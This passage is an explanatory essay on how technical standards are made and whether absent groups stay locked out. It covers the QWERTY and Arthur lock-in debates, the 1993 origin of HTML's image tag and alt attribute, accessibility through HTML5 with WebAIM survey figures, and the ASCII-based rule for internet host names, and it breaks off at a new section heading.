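# Groups missing from early technical standard-setting, and whether their absence became locked in

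## How technical standards are made and what lock-in means

A technical standard is a shared specification that lets products work together or sets how makers build or test them. Examples include the width of a railway track and the order of the keys on a keyboard. Most people rely on hundreds of standards without noticing. *Levelling the Standardization Playing Field in a Globalized Digital Economy* (Srivastava and Mainwaring, 2022) cites a count of 251 in a single laptop, which includes only the standards that let its parts and programs work with other products.

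Standards often outlast the reasons for them. The most common railway gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from coal tramways near Newcastle, where the engineer George Stephenson learned his trade when horses still pulled the carts. According to Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, Stephenson simply kept using the gauge he knew. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although most engineers have preferred a broader gauge.

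A small group usually makes the main choices in a standard during a short early period, when those choices are still easy to change. Everyone else lives with the result, sometimes for decades. Critics have raised this complaint on behalf of disabled users of the early web, people who write in non-Latin scripts, small telecom firms, women in car crashes, and pedestrians and cyclists. Similar complaints now concern standards for AI agents (AI systems that act through other software to reach a goal) and for AI evaluation (testing what AI systems can do). Judging these complaints requires knowing how standards are made and whether early choices really constrain people who come later. Economists have debated the second question since the 1980s.

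### Three routes to a standard

In *Multi-mode standardisation*, Wiegmann, de Vries and Blind sort the research by whether competition, cooperation or authority brings people to a common solution.

When the market sets a standard, firms launch rival designs and buyers choose between them. Often one design wins and becomes a de facto standard, which others follow because a widely used product does. The image tag in HTML, the language of web pages, spread this way from a popular browser. A single company may have settled every detail before the first sale, and outsiders have a say only as customers.

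On the committee route, people agree on one solution before products reach the market. They meet in formal standards bodies, such as ISO, which covers most industries internationally, and ETSI, which covers telecommunications in Europe, or in consortia that companies form around a particular technology. Nobody has to use the result, though customers and business partners may insist on it. Of the 251 laptop standards, consortia wrote 112, formal standards bodies 90 and individual companies 49, so committees of some kind wrote about four in five.

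The third route is regulation, in which a government writes a specification itself, as the French state did with units of measurement in the eighteenth century, or makes an existing one compulsory. Outsiders then have to lobby officials or go through their elected representatives. Büthe (2010), in *Standards for Global Markets*, counts four routes instead of three, partly by distinguishing cases where one public agency has sole authority over an issue from cases where several agencies compete for acceptance.

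Many important standards were made by more than one route. Governments and committees together produced GSM, the European mobile phone standard, while web browsers developed through both market rivalry and committee work. In the European Union, the Commission asks standards bodies to write harmonised standards, and products that follow them are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A group shut out at one stage may therefore still have a chance to take part at another.

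### Consensus, membership and cost

Committees aim for consensus, which is weaker than unanimity. ISO's definition requires general agreement and no sustained opposition on substantive issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The chair has to judge which objections are sustained and which interests are important, and an interest with no representative on the committee cannot sustain an objection.

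At ISO, a group of experts drafts a text, and national standards bodies vote on it once the responsible committee reaches consensus. According to the Japanese Standards Association, as of 2026 a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members (national bodies that have signed up to work on the subject) are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 24 participating members and six other countries vote, 16 yes votes among the 24 meet the first condition, but the eight noes break the second because they are more than a quarter of the 30 votes. Under an earlier edition of its rules, ISO did not count abstentions or allow proxy votes, so a country that abstained because it had nobody able to study a draft did not affect the result. The same rules encouraged "twinning", in which an experienced national body helps a less experienced one to take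 part.

Who may join depends on the standards body. ISO admits one national body per country, and the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, admits whichever body the national government designates. The IETF, which writes the internet's core protocols, has no formal membership, and anyone may join its mailing lists. Consortia mostly admit organisations. Updegrove, a lawyer who helps set up consortia, noted in *Standards Stakeholders* (2006) that only a few of them gave individuals a meaningful role. Consortia knew that standards affected consumers, but rarely considered consumers' needs except through market research.

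Fees are the most visible cost of joining. In 2006, by Updegrove's account, top-tier consortium membership typically cost between $10,000 and $50,000 a year, and up to $1 million in the most ambitious efforts. The fee bought a seat in the working groups and usually a place on the board, or a say in choosing its members. The board decided which standards the consortium would write.

Staff time can cost more than the fees. For *Who influences standardisation processes?*, Ingvarson (2025) sat in on international, European and Swedish committees on risk management from September 2020 to December 2023, and logged almost a hundred activities and three hundred hours, or about eight full working weeks. One ISO task group met 51 times just to study what its parent committee should do next. Because of the pandemic, these meetings were all online. In ordinary times, participants would also have had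 to pay for flights and hotels, which a large manufacturer can treat as a routine expense but a charity or a ten-person firm usually cannot.

### David and Arthur on lock-in

Being absent when a standard is set would matter little if latecomers could easily replace one that suited them badly. The claim that they often cannot goes back to two Stanford economists, Paul David and Brian Arthur.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the history of the keyboard most people still use. Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars jammed when struck in quick succession, and Sholes spent six years rearranging the letters to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over manufacturing, and its mechanics finished the layout. QWERTY could still have been displaced at that point, and David estimates that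 the United States had little more than 5,000 such machines at the start of the 1880s. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam and offered a keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the middle of the 1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

David's explanation begins with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers first taught on Remington's keyboard. Three conditions then locked in the QWERTY layout. The first was technical interrelatedness, meaning that a typewriter was worth more to an office that could hire people who knew its keys. The second was economies of scale, since each QWERTY machine sold gave typists more reason to learn QWERTY, and each trained typist gave offices more reason to buy a QWERTY machine. The third was that the investment was hard to reverse. A manufacturer could rearrange its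 keys cheaply, but typists could not easily unlearn their skill, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Later users chose freely, David wrote, but under circumstances in which "neither they nor their interests figured".

Arthur built a small mathematical model of the same process, first in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and then in a 1989 article that has over 13,000 citations, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*. In the model, two technologies, A and B, do the same job. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each must choose one and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each person gains a fixed amount from a technology that reflects this preference, plus a bonus for each earlier adopter of that technology, because a technology with more users attracts more improvements and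 more people who know how to use it.

Take someone who gains 5 from B and 2 from A, with a bonus of 0.1 per earlier adopter. This person chooses A when 2 + 0.1 × (adopters of A) exceeds 5 + 0.1 × (adopters of B). Rearranged, A's lead must exceed (5 − 2) ÷ 0.1 = 30. The web appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives the same threshold in general form. With B standing at 100 adopters, the choice looks like this:

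| Adopters of A | A's lead | Value of A to this user | Value of B to this user | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 12 | 15 | B |
| 120 | 20 | 14 | 15 | B |
| 130 | 30 | 15 | 15 | Indifferent |
| 131 | 31 | 15.1 | 15 | A |
| 200 | 100 | 22 | 15 | A |

Once A's lead reaches 31, everyone chooses A, including people who prefer B, so the lead can only grow. Arthur called this point an absorbing barrier, and in the model lock-in means reaching it. If the people who prefer A have the mirror-image tastes (5 from A, 2 from B), there is a matching barrier when B leads by 31.

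Between the two barriers, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. If the technologies start level, each has an even chance of winning, and an average of 961 people choose before one locks in. If A is already ahead by 10, its chance of winning is 41 in 62, or 66 per cent. With a lead of 20, it is 82 per cent. Each arrival changes the odds slightly until lock-in, after which arrivals have no effect on them.

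Suppose that the people who prefer B cannot take part at first, perhaps because the product is too expensive or because neither version works for them yet. If the first 31 adopters all prefer A and choose it, then even if the next ten thousand people prefer B, each of them, choosing alone, will pick A. The subsidy needed to bring one of them over to B grows with A's lead, from 7 at a lead of 100 to 97 at a lead of 1,000. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies cannot shift a market that has locked in.

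If people who prefer B are present from the first day but make up 45 per cent of arrivals instead of half, A wins about 499 times in 500, by the standard formula for such random walks. Being present from the start therefore does almost nothing for a permanent minority when only the number of adopters decides the outcome. A small group may need a committee or a regulator that gives weight to its objection whatever its numbers.

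### Liebowitz and Margolis's objection

In Arthur's model, adopters do not plan or talk to one another, and nobody owns either technology. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this literature, argued that real markets contain people who plan, communicate and own technologies, and that the evidence does not support the famous examples of lock-in.

David had relied on wartime US Navy experiments, which seemed to show that retraining typists from QWERTY to the Dvorak keyboard layout recovered its cost within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found those experiments dubious and judged QWERTY about as good as any alternative. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies they cited put Dvorak's advantage at between two and six per cent at most, too little to cover the cost of retraining.

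*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, disputes the popular story that VHS beat a better video format, Betamax, through luck and momentum. It shows that the two machines were technically almost the same, except that VHS used a larger cassette and could record for longer. Sony's Betamax had the American market nearly to itself for almost two years, but this early lead did not protect it once buyers had an alternative they preferred. VHS went on sale there in the summer of 1977 with a four-hour recording time, and within months it was outselling Betamax.

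Their theoretical argument concerns a second example of Arthur's, in which all users are alike. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter, and its value rises by 1 with every ten adopters. Technology B starts at 4 but rises by 3 with every ten. Each newcomer takes A, although B would be worth more to everyone once enough people used it. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that an owner of B could profit by paying people to start using it and recovering the money from later users. On Arthur's figures, the owner would pay the first twenty adopters a little over 60 in total, after which B beats an unused A without a subsidy. Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, quotes a laboratory study in which players never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty rounds of competition. This gives Liebowitz and Margolis some support, though players in a laboratory don't have decades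 of equipment and training to abandon.

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence, the general term for outcomes that depend on their own history. In the first degree, an early choice lasts, but it was as good as any other. In the second, the choice proves to be a mistake, though nobody could have known so at the time. Only the third degree involves what they call a remediable error. For an error to qualify, people must have passed over a feasible option that somebody knew, or could have found out, was better after counting every cost, including the cost of getting people to agree. They doubted that such errors are common.

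Defenders of David and Arthur had several replies. Puffert observes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the mechanism David described, the early teaching of touch typing on QWERTY alone. David and Arthur also used "lock-in" to mean a stable outcome that nobody can remedy, so a demand for remediable cases does not address their claim. Puffert regards British railways' continued use of small coal wagons as a strong case of real inefficiency.

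Puffert also points out that the three degrees measure total benefit and leave out who wins and who loses, which matters more for missing groups. A standard can be the best available for its users as a whole and still serve one group badly for fifty years, and the strict test would find no error. It therefore makes sense to use "lock-in" more loosely, to mean that a standard stays in use because switching costs too much, even though many people would prefer another. This definition leaves open whether anyone made a mistake. The strict test is still useful for its second requirement, that somebody knew. If a committee settles a question in ignorance while people outside the room could have answered it, the knowledge existed, and the error was avoidable if asking them would have been easy.

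### Kinds of absence and four questions

Complaints about absence can refer to different situations, which call for different remedies. In some cases, no member of the group took part as a buyer, delegate or official while the choices were open. In others, the group joined after the standard had an installed base, the products, documents and trained users that already depend on it. Latecomers usually have to settle for a retrofit, an addition that serves them without changing the original design.

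A group may also have been present but overruled. Chairs control the agenda and the summing-up, and Ingvarson found that fluent English speakers carried more weight in international meetings than others did. More invitations would not help people who came, made their case and lost. Other groups have been represented only by outsiders, as when companies report what their customers want. A good representative may do better than a tired volunteer from the group, but the group cannot easily correct a bad one. The categories can overlap. Srivastava and Mainwaring describe countries that send delegates to meetings for years without ever proposing a standard, which has most of the same effects as being absent.

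Four questions help to sort out any particular case:

1. Who was absent, and from where? A group can be missing from the committee and plentiful among the buyers, or the reverse.
2. What was fixed? An optional feature that a later version can add is a much smaller matter than a choice on which every product depends.
3. What happened when they arrived? The standard may have changed quickly, gained a retrofit, or stayed as it was.
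4. Would earlier presence have changed the result?

The last question is the hardest to answer, because we can't rerun history. Even in Arthur's model, where the observer knows everybody's tastes, the answer is only a probability. With A ahead by 10, one more adopter of B lowers A's chance of winning from 66 to 65 per cent, and no one could tell afterwards whether that person had decided the outcome.

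In real cases, it is harder to isolate the effect of a group's absence. Groups stay away from committees because they lack money, numbers or legal rights, and they might have lost the argument for the same reasons had they attended. Technical limits may have ruled out what they needed, whoever took part. The recorded cases also mislead, because people write histories of absent groups that suffered and rarely record absent groups that did well under a standard.

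Some evidence can help establish whether a group's absence affected a standard. Minutes or mailing lists may show that somebody proposed the alternative at the time, and why the others rejected it. A similar standard from another country, written with the group present, gives a rough comparison. If the standard was fixed quickly and cheaply once the group joined, probably nobody had asked for the change before. A long fight suggests that someone with influence preferred the original, although it may only reflect the cost of changing millions of products already in use.

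## Disabled users and images in early HTML

HTML's alt attribute lets an author attach a short text to an image for people who cannot see it. Screen readers speak this text aloud or send it to a Braille display, and some AI agents now use it too. The usual complaint about the early web is that sighted programmers invented the image tag without considering blind readers, who have suffered for it ever since. Many of the programmers' emails survive, so it is possible to check both claims.

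### Fifteen days in 1993

In early 1993 web pages held only text, and readers clicked a link to open a picture in a separate window. On 25 February Marc Andreessen (1993), in *proposed new tag: IMG*, suggested putting pictures on the page itself. Andreessen, a student at the University of Illinois, was building a browser called Mosaic and sent the proposal to www-talk, the mailing list where the web's developers discussed HTML. The tag, which already worked in Mosaic, had one compulsory part, `SRC`, which gave the address of the image file. A browser that could not display the file could do "whatever it wants instead", and Mosaic would show a stock placeholder picture.

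Tony Johnson (1993), who was writing a rival browser at SLAC, a physics laboratory in California, replied about two hours later. Johnson's browser had a similar tag with an extra `NAME` attribute, which could specify what a line-mode (text-only) browser should show in place of the picture. Johnson was also considering an ordinary link with an added instruction: `<A HREF="..." INCLUDE>See photo</A>`. Newer browsers would replace "See photo" with the picture, and older ones would show the link.

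Tim Berners-Lee (1993), the web's inventor, had imagined a similar design, with a link around the word "Figure" and a marker telling the browser to embed the picture there. A browser that did not understand the marker would still work. In a second message, Berners-Lee added that readers as well as authors might want to choose which pictures appeared on the page. Both link designs put words between an opening and a closing tag, so every picture would have come with some text. `IMG` has no closing tag, so it cannot enclose text in this way.

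Andreessen was receptive to these suggestions but changed very little. He wrote that Johnson's name hint sounded "like a good idea". When Berners-Lee asked to leave HTML alone until it had entered the internet's formal standards process, Andreessen agreed in principle but warned that some browsers would add images anyway, "even if it's not standard". Jay Weber (1993) objected to adding a special tag for each medium, and on 2 March Berners-Lee proposed turning `IMG` into a general tag that could embed any type of document.

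On 12 March Andreessen turned down a general tag because it raised awkward problems, such as two documents that embed each other, and Mosaic 0.10 was nearly ready. Mosaic would use `IMG SRC`, which had no place for Johnson's name hint. The formative period had lasted fifteen days. Mosaic became hugely popular, and its tag spread with it. More than thirty years later WHATWG, the group of browser makers that now maintains the HTML standard, still tells authors to embed a picture with the `img` element and its `src` attribute.

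Nobody in these exchanges mentioned blind readers. Some participants, including the web's inventor, were concerned about line-mode browsers, and a page that made sense on a text terminal would usually have made sense when read aloud. Their arguments would therefore have helped blind readers too, but they lost. A blind programmer on the list might have done better with a smaller request, since Andreessen already liked the name hint and including it would have taken one more attribute.

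### How alt entered the standard

The `ALT` attribute arrived seven months later. On 21 September 1993, in *ALT tag used in IMG*, Frans van Hoesel (1993) told the www-talk mailing list about a suggestion from "Lou", probably Lou Montulli, who helped write the text browser Lynx. Line-mode browsers were printing "[IMAGE]" in place of pictures. With `ALT`, they would print the author's own words, or nothing if the value was empty. Van Hoesel had already added it to an online exhibition and found the text version much improved. His message didn't mention blind readers either.

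Over the next year a working group of the IETF began writing HTML 2.0, the first formal standard for the language. The September 1994 draft, which its editor Dan Connolly (1994) sent to the group, required alt only in "Level 0" documents, the most basic class. The final text, *Hypertext Markup Language* (Berners-Lee and Connolly, 1995), appeared in November 1995. It let authors omit alt, and its section on images, which *Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia* reproduces, says only that browsers "may process" the alt text instead of the picture.

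### Braille and speech in HTML 2.0

On 1 September 1994, Yuri Rubinsky (1994) presented the needs of blind readers to the HTML working group in *HTML and the Visually Impaired*, and the group listened. Rubinsky ran SoftQuad, a Toronto software company, and belonged to the International Committee for Accessible Document Design (ICADD), which had worked out how to convert electronic textbooks into Braille. George Kerscher, who is blind, chaired ICADD's technical committee. ICADD's method was already part of an ISO standard for electronic manuscripts.

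Rubinsky made two proposals. One was to add a handful of tags to HTML that textbooks needed, such as tags for sidebars and for the page numbers of the printed edition. Any web browser could then have opened an ICADD textbook, and a blind student whose teacher set pages 77 to 86 could have found them. Connolly warned against trying to "shoehorn everything into HTML" and preferred to treat ICADD files as a separate format. HTML 2.0 did not include these tags.

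The other proposal was to build conversion instructions into HTML's definition, and it won support at once. HTML 2.0 was an application of SGML, a general system for defining markup languages. In SGML, a document type definition (DTD) lists every tag and attribute in a language, and it can fix an attribute's value for every use of a tag. ICADD used this feature to attach a hidden instruction to each tag, in attributes whose names began with SDA, for SGML Document Access. Page authors did not have to type the instructions or even know they existed.

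A conversion program read the page together with the DTD and swapped each HTML tag for its equivalent in a set of 28 that Braille software understood. It could also insert words that a sighted reader would get from the layout. The result could go to a Braille printer, a large-print formatter or a speech synthesiser. These are some of the instructions that Jeff Suttor (1994), in *Status: SDA -> HTML 2.0 for ICADD*, circulated that November:

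| HTML tag | Instruction to the converter | What reached the reader |
|---|---|---|
| `P` | Replace with `Para` | A paragraph |
| `EM` or `CITE` | Replace with `It` | Italic emphasis |
| `FORM` | Insert "Form:" before it and "Form End." after it | Words marking where the form began and ended |
| `IMG` | Insert a figure containing the alt text | The alt text, if the author had written any |

The method was weakest at handling pictures. ISO's annex describing it acknowledged that a sighted person would have to describe each image, and recommended leaving a marker in the file for a Braille transcriber. A textbook publisher could hire a transcriber, but someone browsing the web had only the alt text, which was optional.

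Tom Magliery (1994) reported in *ICADD additions to HTML DTD* that committee members at a Chicago meeting had unanimously agreed to include the attributes. Suttor set up a conversion server at UCLA, and by mid-January 1995 it had converted well over a thousand files. Some requests came at the same hour every day, which Rubinsky (1995), in *Final DTD*, took as a sign that people had scheduled regular jobs. Rubinsky and Suttor then cut back the markers for transcribers, because an individual reader would have no expert at hand. They accepted that some conversions would be slightly misleading.

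HTML 2.0 included the attributes, but the next version dropped them. In May 1996 a reader of the W3C's HTML mailing list asked why they were missing from the draft of HTML 3.2. Murray Altheim (1996), of the browser company Spyglass, replied that they tied HTML to one version of another markup language, and that a separate conversion file would do the job better. Connolly (1996) agreed and invited ICADD's members to write it up as their own specification.

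Altheim's technical argument had merit, as Rubinsky had conceded in December 1994. Rubinsky (1994) gave political reasons for putting the instructions inside the DTD. Doing so made funding easier to get and stopped the owners of a DTD from promising to handle Braille later in a separate file. Rubinsky died in January 1996, four months before the owners of HTML proposed a separate file. Neither HTML 3.2 nor HTML 4 included the attributes.

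### Why the committee seat mattered so little

The attributes were defined in a DTD that popular browsers did not use. Mosaic and its commercial successor, Netscape, interpreted tags with their own code and displayed whatever they recognised. Magliery, who worked at the centre that produced Mosaic, had assured the group that the change would cause no problems for existing browsers. This probably helps to explain the unanimous vote, since no browser maker had to do any work. But because the browsers did not use the attributes, blind people benefited only if they knew about a conversion service and sent pages through it.

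In *Design of HTML (Mosaic) Pages to Increase their Accessibility* (January 1995), Gregg Vanderheiden of the Trace R&D Center at the University of Wisconsin advised page authors to write alt text but not to rely on it, because graphical browsers did not yet support it. He recommended also putting the description in the running text, inside the link. He further suggested keeping a second, text-only version of each page, with a note at the bottom for moving between the two.

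Other features had no workaround inside HTML. An image map is a picture whose parts lead to different pages when clicked, and Vanderheiden called it "completely inaccessible to people who are blind". Even with a description of the picture, blind readers did not know where to click. Screen readers also struggled with some elements of forms, and with tables that set paragraphs side by side. For nearly all of these, the advice was to supply the same content again in another form, which left the work to millions of page authors. Vanderheiden wrote the guide in cooperation with Mosaic's own access project, so the browser's makers knew about the problem by 1995, but Mosaic did not yet display alt text.

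Browser makers also decided what happened to a better image tag. In June 1995 Connolly answered someone who wanted to put formatted text and links inside `alt`, which could hold only plain text because SGML does not look for tags inside an attribute. The proposed `FIG` tag could hold both, and had been in draft for years. According to a later mailing-list post, *Re: So, what's left?*, Netscape declined to implement it that year because it was "too resource intensive". The post is only a recollection, but `FIG` did disappear.

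### The W3C's accessibility programme

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which Berners-Lee had founded in 1994, took over HTML from the IETF and in 1997 set up the Web Accessibility Initiative. Disabled people, disability organisations, companies and researchers could now work on web standards in the same groups. In June 1997 T. V. Raman, a blind computer scientist then at Adobe, asked on one of the initiative's lists how non-visual browsers should treat decorative pictures. HTML 4 was still being drafted, and Dave Raggett (1997), one of its editors, suggested an empty alt, as van Hoesel had in a 1993 message about text terminals.

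HTML 4 was finished in December 1997 and made `alt` compulsory. A proposal that Al Gilman circulated on the accessibility list that year also asked for a longer description, which could include headings, lists and links, especially for image maps. In *Re: IMG ALT attribute in HTML 4.0*, written that September, Raggett (1997) weighed two ways to provide it. Authors could switch to `OBJECT`, a general embedding tag that could hold substitute content between its opening and closing tags, much as Berners-Lee had wanted. But this depended on both big browser makers supporting `OBJECT` properly and on people upgrading quickly. The alternative was to add a `longdesc` attribute to `IMG`, pointing to a separate page with the full description.

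The W3C's *Objects, Images, and Applets*, part of the 1999 revision of HTML 4, lets page authors describe a picture either in plain text, using the `alt` attribute of `IMG`, or in marked-up content inside `OBJECT`. It also says that browsers "must render alternate text" when they cannot or will not display a picture, where HTML 2.0 had said "may". `OBJECT` never displaced `IMG`, which already worked everywhere, so only the smaller retrofit succeeded, and alternate text for `IMG` kept its 1993 limit to plain text.

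The W3C also wrote rules for people who build pages. The first Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) came out in May 1999 and began with text equivalents for all non-text content. Later editions turned the advice into testable criteria at levels A, AA and AAA, and many accessibility laws now refer to level AA. Separate guidelines cover browsers and the programs used to write pages.

A group of accessibility specialists reviews drafts of new W3C specifications and raises problems before the W3C approves them. As a result, disabled users' needs are considered in every W3C standard, even when its writers did not think to ask about them. The reviewers can delay a specification, but neither they nor the W3C can make a company change its browser.

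### The HTML5 disputes

That limit became important when the browser makers regained control of HTML. In 2004 Apple, Mozilla and Opera formed the WHATWG because they disliked the W3C's direction for the language. Ian Hickson of Google edited their draft, which became the basis of HTML5, and the W3C joined the work in 2007.

Early drafts let authors omit alt in some cases. The standard example was a photo-sharing site where someone uploads thousands of pictures at once without descriptions. If HTML required alt text, the site's programmers would fill it with file names or an empty value, and an empty value makes a screen reader skip the picture as decoration. Leaving alt out would at least let software detect that nobody had described the picture. Accessibility specialists replied that most authors who left it out knew what their pictures showed. An error message from a validator, a program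 that checks pages against the standard, was one of the few things that reminded them to add it.

Alt stayed compulsory as a general rule, with narrow exceptions for images whose content the site cannot know. A joint accessibility task force wrote the W3C's detailed guidance for authors, *alt techniques*, and the accessibility reviewers approved its publication. Later evidence gives some support to each argument. Wissiak's *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report* quotes 2026 figures in which 10.8 per cent of images with alternative text had something useless or repetitive, such as a file name or the word "image", as Hickson expected. But more than half of popular home pages still had at least one image with no alt at all, so many authors ignored the rule instead of filling the attribute with junk.

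Longdesc fared worse. The browser makers wanted to remove it because few web authors used it and many of those used it incorrectly. They also argued that most people couldn't see the description, so nobody noticed when it was missing or out of date. An ordinary link to the description, they said, would serve everyone. Defenders answered that publishers of textbooks and exams needed longdesc, and that low use proved little when most browsers gave readers no way to open the description.

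WebAIM (2019), an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, surveyed a million home pages and found longdesc on only 0.2 per cent of them. Half of the 12,051 longdesc attributes it found had an invalid value, such as an image's file name. The browser makers were right about how people used the attribute, although these figures cannot show how many authors would have used it if browsers had supported it well. The W3C published longdesc as a separate specification in 2015, much as Connolly had offered ICADD in 1996. The WHATWG's version of HTML, which browsers follow, lists it as obsolete.

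### The WebAIM Million

WebAIM has repeated its survey every year. Its program, WAVE, loads the home pages of a million popular sites and checks for failures of the W3C's guidelines after each page's scripts and styles have run. In 2019 it detected at least one failure on 97.8 per cent of pages. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) reports that the rate reached a low of 94.8 per cent in 2025 and rose to 95.9 per cent in 2026. Ott thinks a statistician would attribute the rise to normal variation.

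| Home pages in the WebAIM survey | 2019 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one detected failure | 97.8% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| At least one image with no alternative text | 68% | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Detected errors per page | 59.6 | 51 | 56.1 |
| Page elements per page | 782 | 1,257 | 1,437 |
| Images per page | 36.7 | 58.6 | 66.6 |

The survey misses many problems. WebAIM estimated in 2019 that software can detect only about a quarter of possible failures, and HTTP Archive, which runs similar tests on a larger set of pages, puts the figure for popular tools at under half. WAVE can detect alt text but mostly cannot tell whether it describes the picture, and it counts an empty alt as correct even when the picture matters. The survey also covers only home pages, and it changed its source for the list of popular sites after 2019.

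The headline figure is too harsh in one respect, because it counts a page with one faint line of text as a failure, just like a page that a blind person cannot use at all. Low-contrast text, which has nothing to do with `IMG`, is the most common fault, found on 83.9 per cent of pages in 2026. The rate per element has improved far more than the rate per page. In 2019 a disabled user would meet a detected error on one element in 13. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) puts the 2026 rate at one in 26.

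In 2019 a third of all images lacked alternative text. By 2025 the share had fallen to 18.5 per cent (WebAIM, 2025). But pages had more images by then, so the number without alternative text fell only from about 12 per page to 11, and a blind visitor to a typical home page was hardly better off.

### Design lock-in or later neglect

These figures can't be traced directly to Andreessen's email. By 1999 every author could attach text to any picture, the standard required authors to include it and browsers to show it, and the W3C had published guidelines on how to write it. A gap in HTML's syntax therefore doesn't explain why so many pages since then have lacked alt text.

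The survey points to habits and tools instead. Every site builder uses the same image tag, so a defect in the 1993 tag would affect all sites alike. Yet in 2025, pages made with Webflow averaged 28.4 detected errors and pages made with 1C-Bitrix averaged 97. Pages under the .gov domain, many of whose owners have legal duties to be accessible, averaged 19.6, against 51 for the whole sample. Pages in English averaged 39.8 and pages in Korean 86.4, and Wissiak notes that most guidance on accessibility is in English. These counts include every kind of error, and WebAIM warns that a tool's presence on a page does not prove that the tool caused the errors.

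The share of pages that fail to declare their language, which a screen reader needs to choose the right pronunciation, fell from 33.1 per cent in 2019 to 13.5 per cent in 2026. A developer can fix that fault once, in a template, but alt text takes a person's judgement for each picture, and a page without it looks the same to its author.

Early browsers made the habit worse. The History of the Web's *The Origin of the IMG Tag* recounts that these browsers showed alt text as a pop-up label when the mouse passed over a picture, so web authors filled it with prompts like "Click Me!" O'Reilly's *Universal Design for Web Applications* gives an estimate that, fifteen years after van Hoesel's message, only 7 per cent of sites provided adequate alt text.

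Enforcement has been weak, though it is hard to say how much stronger rules would achieve. The European Accessibility Act took effect on 28 June 2025, and Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) reports that the next survey had worse results than the last. But that survey was done in February 2026, only about seven months later, and covered sites worldwide, so it is a poor test of a European law. Lancaster and Cutmore, who work for an accessibility consultancy, cite British government monitoring in which testing and accountability did lead to improvement. WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* argues that proven fixes exist but organisations rank them below other priorities.

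Disabled users could still have made some difference if they had been present earlier. A blind participant would have had good reason to press for the link designs of Johnson and Berners-Lee, which would have put words next to every picture. But the words in Johnson's example were "See photo", and in Berners-Lee's "Figure". Pages built that way would probably have had far fewer pictures with no text, but many more with text that told a blind reader nothing.

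The browser may have been a better place to require descriptions of images. Before Mosaic's release there were no pages with `IMG` in them, so Andreessen could have made the browser refuse to show a picture without a description, and authors would have learned to write one when they learned the tag. By the time HTML 4 made alt compulsory, there were millions of pages without it, and a browser that rejected them would have lost its users to one that didn't. Browsers' tolerance of missing descriptions had become an example of the kind of lock-in that David and Arthur described. A blind programmer on www-talk in February 1993 might have asked for strictness, although Andreessen had good reason to refuse because he wanted as many people as possible to put pictures on their pages.

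## Non-Latin scripts and internet names

A host name, such as icann.org, identifies a computer or site on the internet. From the early 1980s, host names could contain only the letters A to Z, the ten digits and the hyphen. This excluded the scripts used to write Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Russian, as well as letters such as the German ü and the Spanish ñ. HTML gained its alt attribute within seven months of the image tag, but host names had no standard way to include other letters until 2003. The last part of the name, such as .org, had to be in Latin letters until 2010.

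### How a committee chose ASCII

The permitted characters came from ASCII, the American Standard Code for Information Interchange, which gives each letter, digit, punctuation mark and control signal a number from 0 to 127. Computers of the 1950s used many different numberings, and NIST's *Code for Information Interchange* explains that an "a" on one machine could be an "m" on another. A subcommittee of the American Standards Association began work on a common code in October 1960, with members from firms such as IBM, Honeywell and AT&T. Within two months they agreed on the letters A to Z, the digits and about eighteen punctuation marks and business symbols. In 1962 two people argued against adding lowercase letters because few users needed them, in a proposal that was itself typed in lowercase.

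Other countries did take part. That May, an ISO working group with British, French, German and Italian members agreed on a layout with the Americans that left three positions after Z for each country to fill. German machines later used them for Ä, Ö and Ü and put the small versions in the matching positions after z, so "bücher" ("books") typed on a German terminal could appear as "b}cher" on an American one. The ITU's telegraph committee also wanted small letters and five accents. That would have made 135 characters, seven more than a seven-bit code can hold, so ISO added the small letters and expected people to type an accent by backspacing and typing it over the letter.

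Delegates could get a draft standard changed to suit their languages. In May 1964 an ISO draft gave the tilde and the circumflex a single code position, in the belief that no language used both. Portuguese does, and after the Portuguese delegation pointed this out at an ITU meeting in Geneva that October, the meeting gave each accent its own position. It also moved the underline after the Soviet delegation explained that Cyrillic needed 31 positions for each case. Soviet machines could then replace the Latin alphabet with the Cyrillic one, though the code's 128 positions could not hold both in full.

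In November 1968 the US government, then the largest buyer of computers, adopted ASCII as a federal standard. NIST considers this probably the most important reason ASCII spread.

### Letters, digits and the hyphen

Far fewer people wrote the host-name rule. In the early 1980s the internet mostly linked American military sites, universities and research laboratories. Its computers found one another through a shared text file, which SRI International, a research institute in California, kept for the US Defense Communications Agency. *DoD Internet Host Table Specification* (Harrenstien, Stahl and Feinler, 1985), also known as RFC 952, set out the file's format when the internet had about 2,000 computers. It kept the alphabet from a 1982 edition. A name could have up to 24 characters, had to start with a letter and could not distinguish capitals from small letters. All three authors worked at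 SRI. The document gives no reason for the choice of alphabet and does not mention other languages.

The Domain Name System (DNS), a network of servers that turn names into numerical addresses, soon replaced the file. Its designers advised people to keep the old rule because mail and remote-login programs expected it. In October 1989 the IETF published RFC 1123, a set of requirements for internet software that let names start with a digit and required software to accept names of up to 63 characters. The first change matched existing practice, since the equipment maker 3Com had registered 3com.com in 1986. The alphabet stayed the same, and by then the internet had nearly 160,000 computers.

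### Why the IETF could not simply widen the rule

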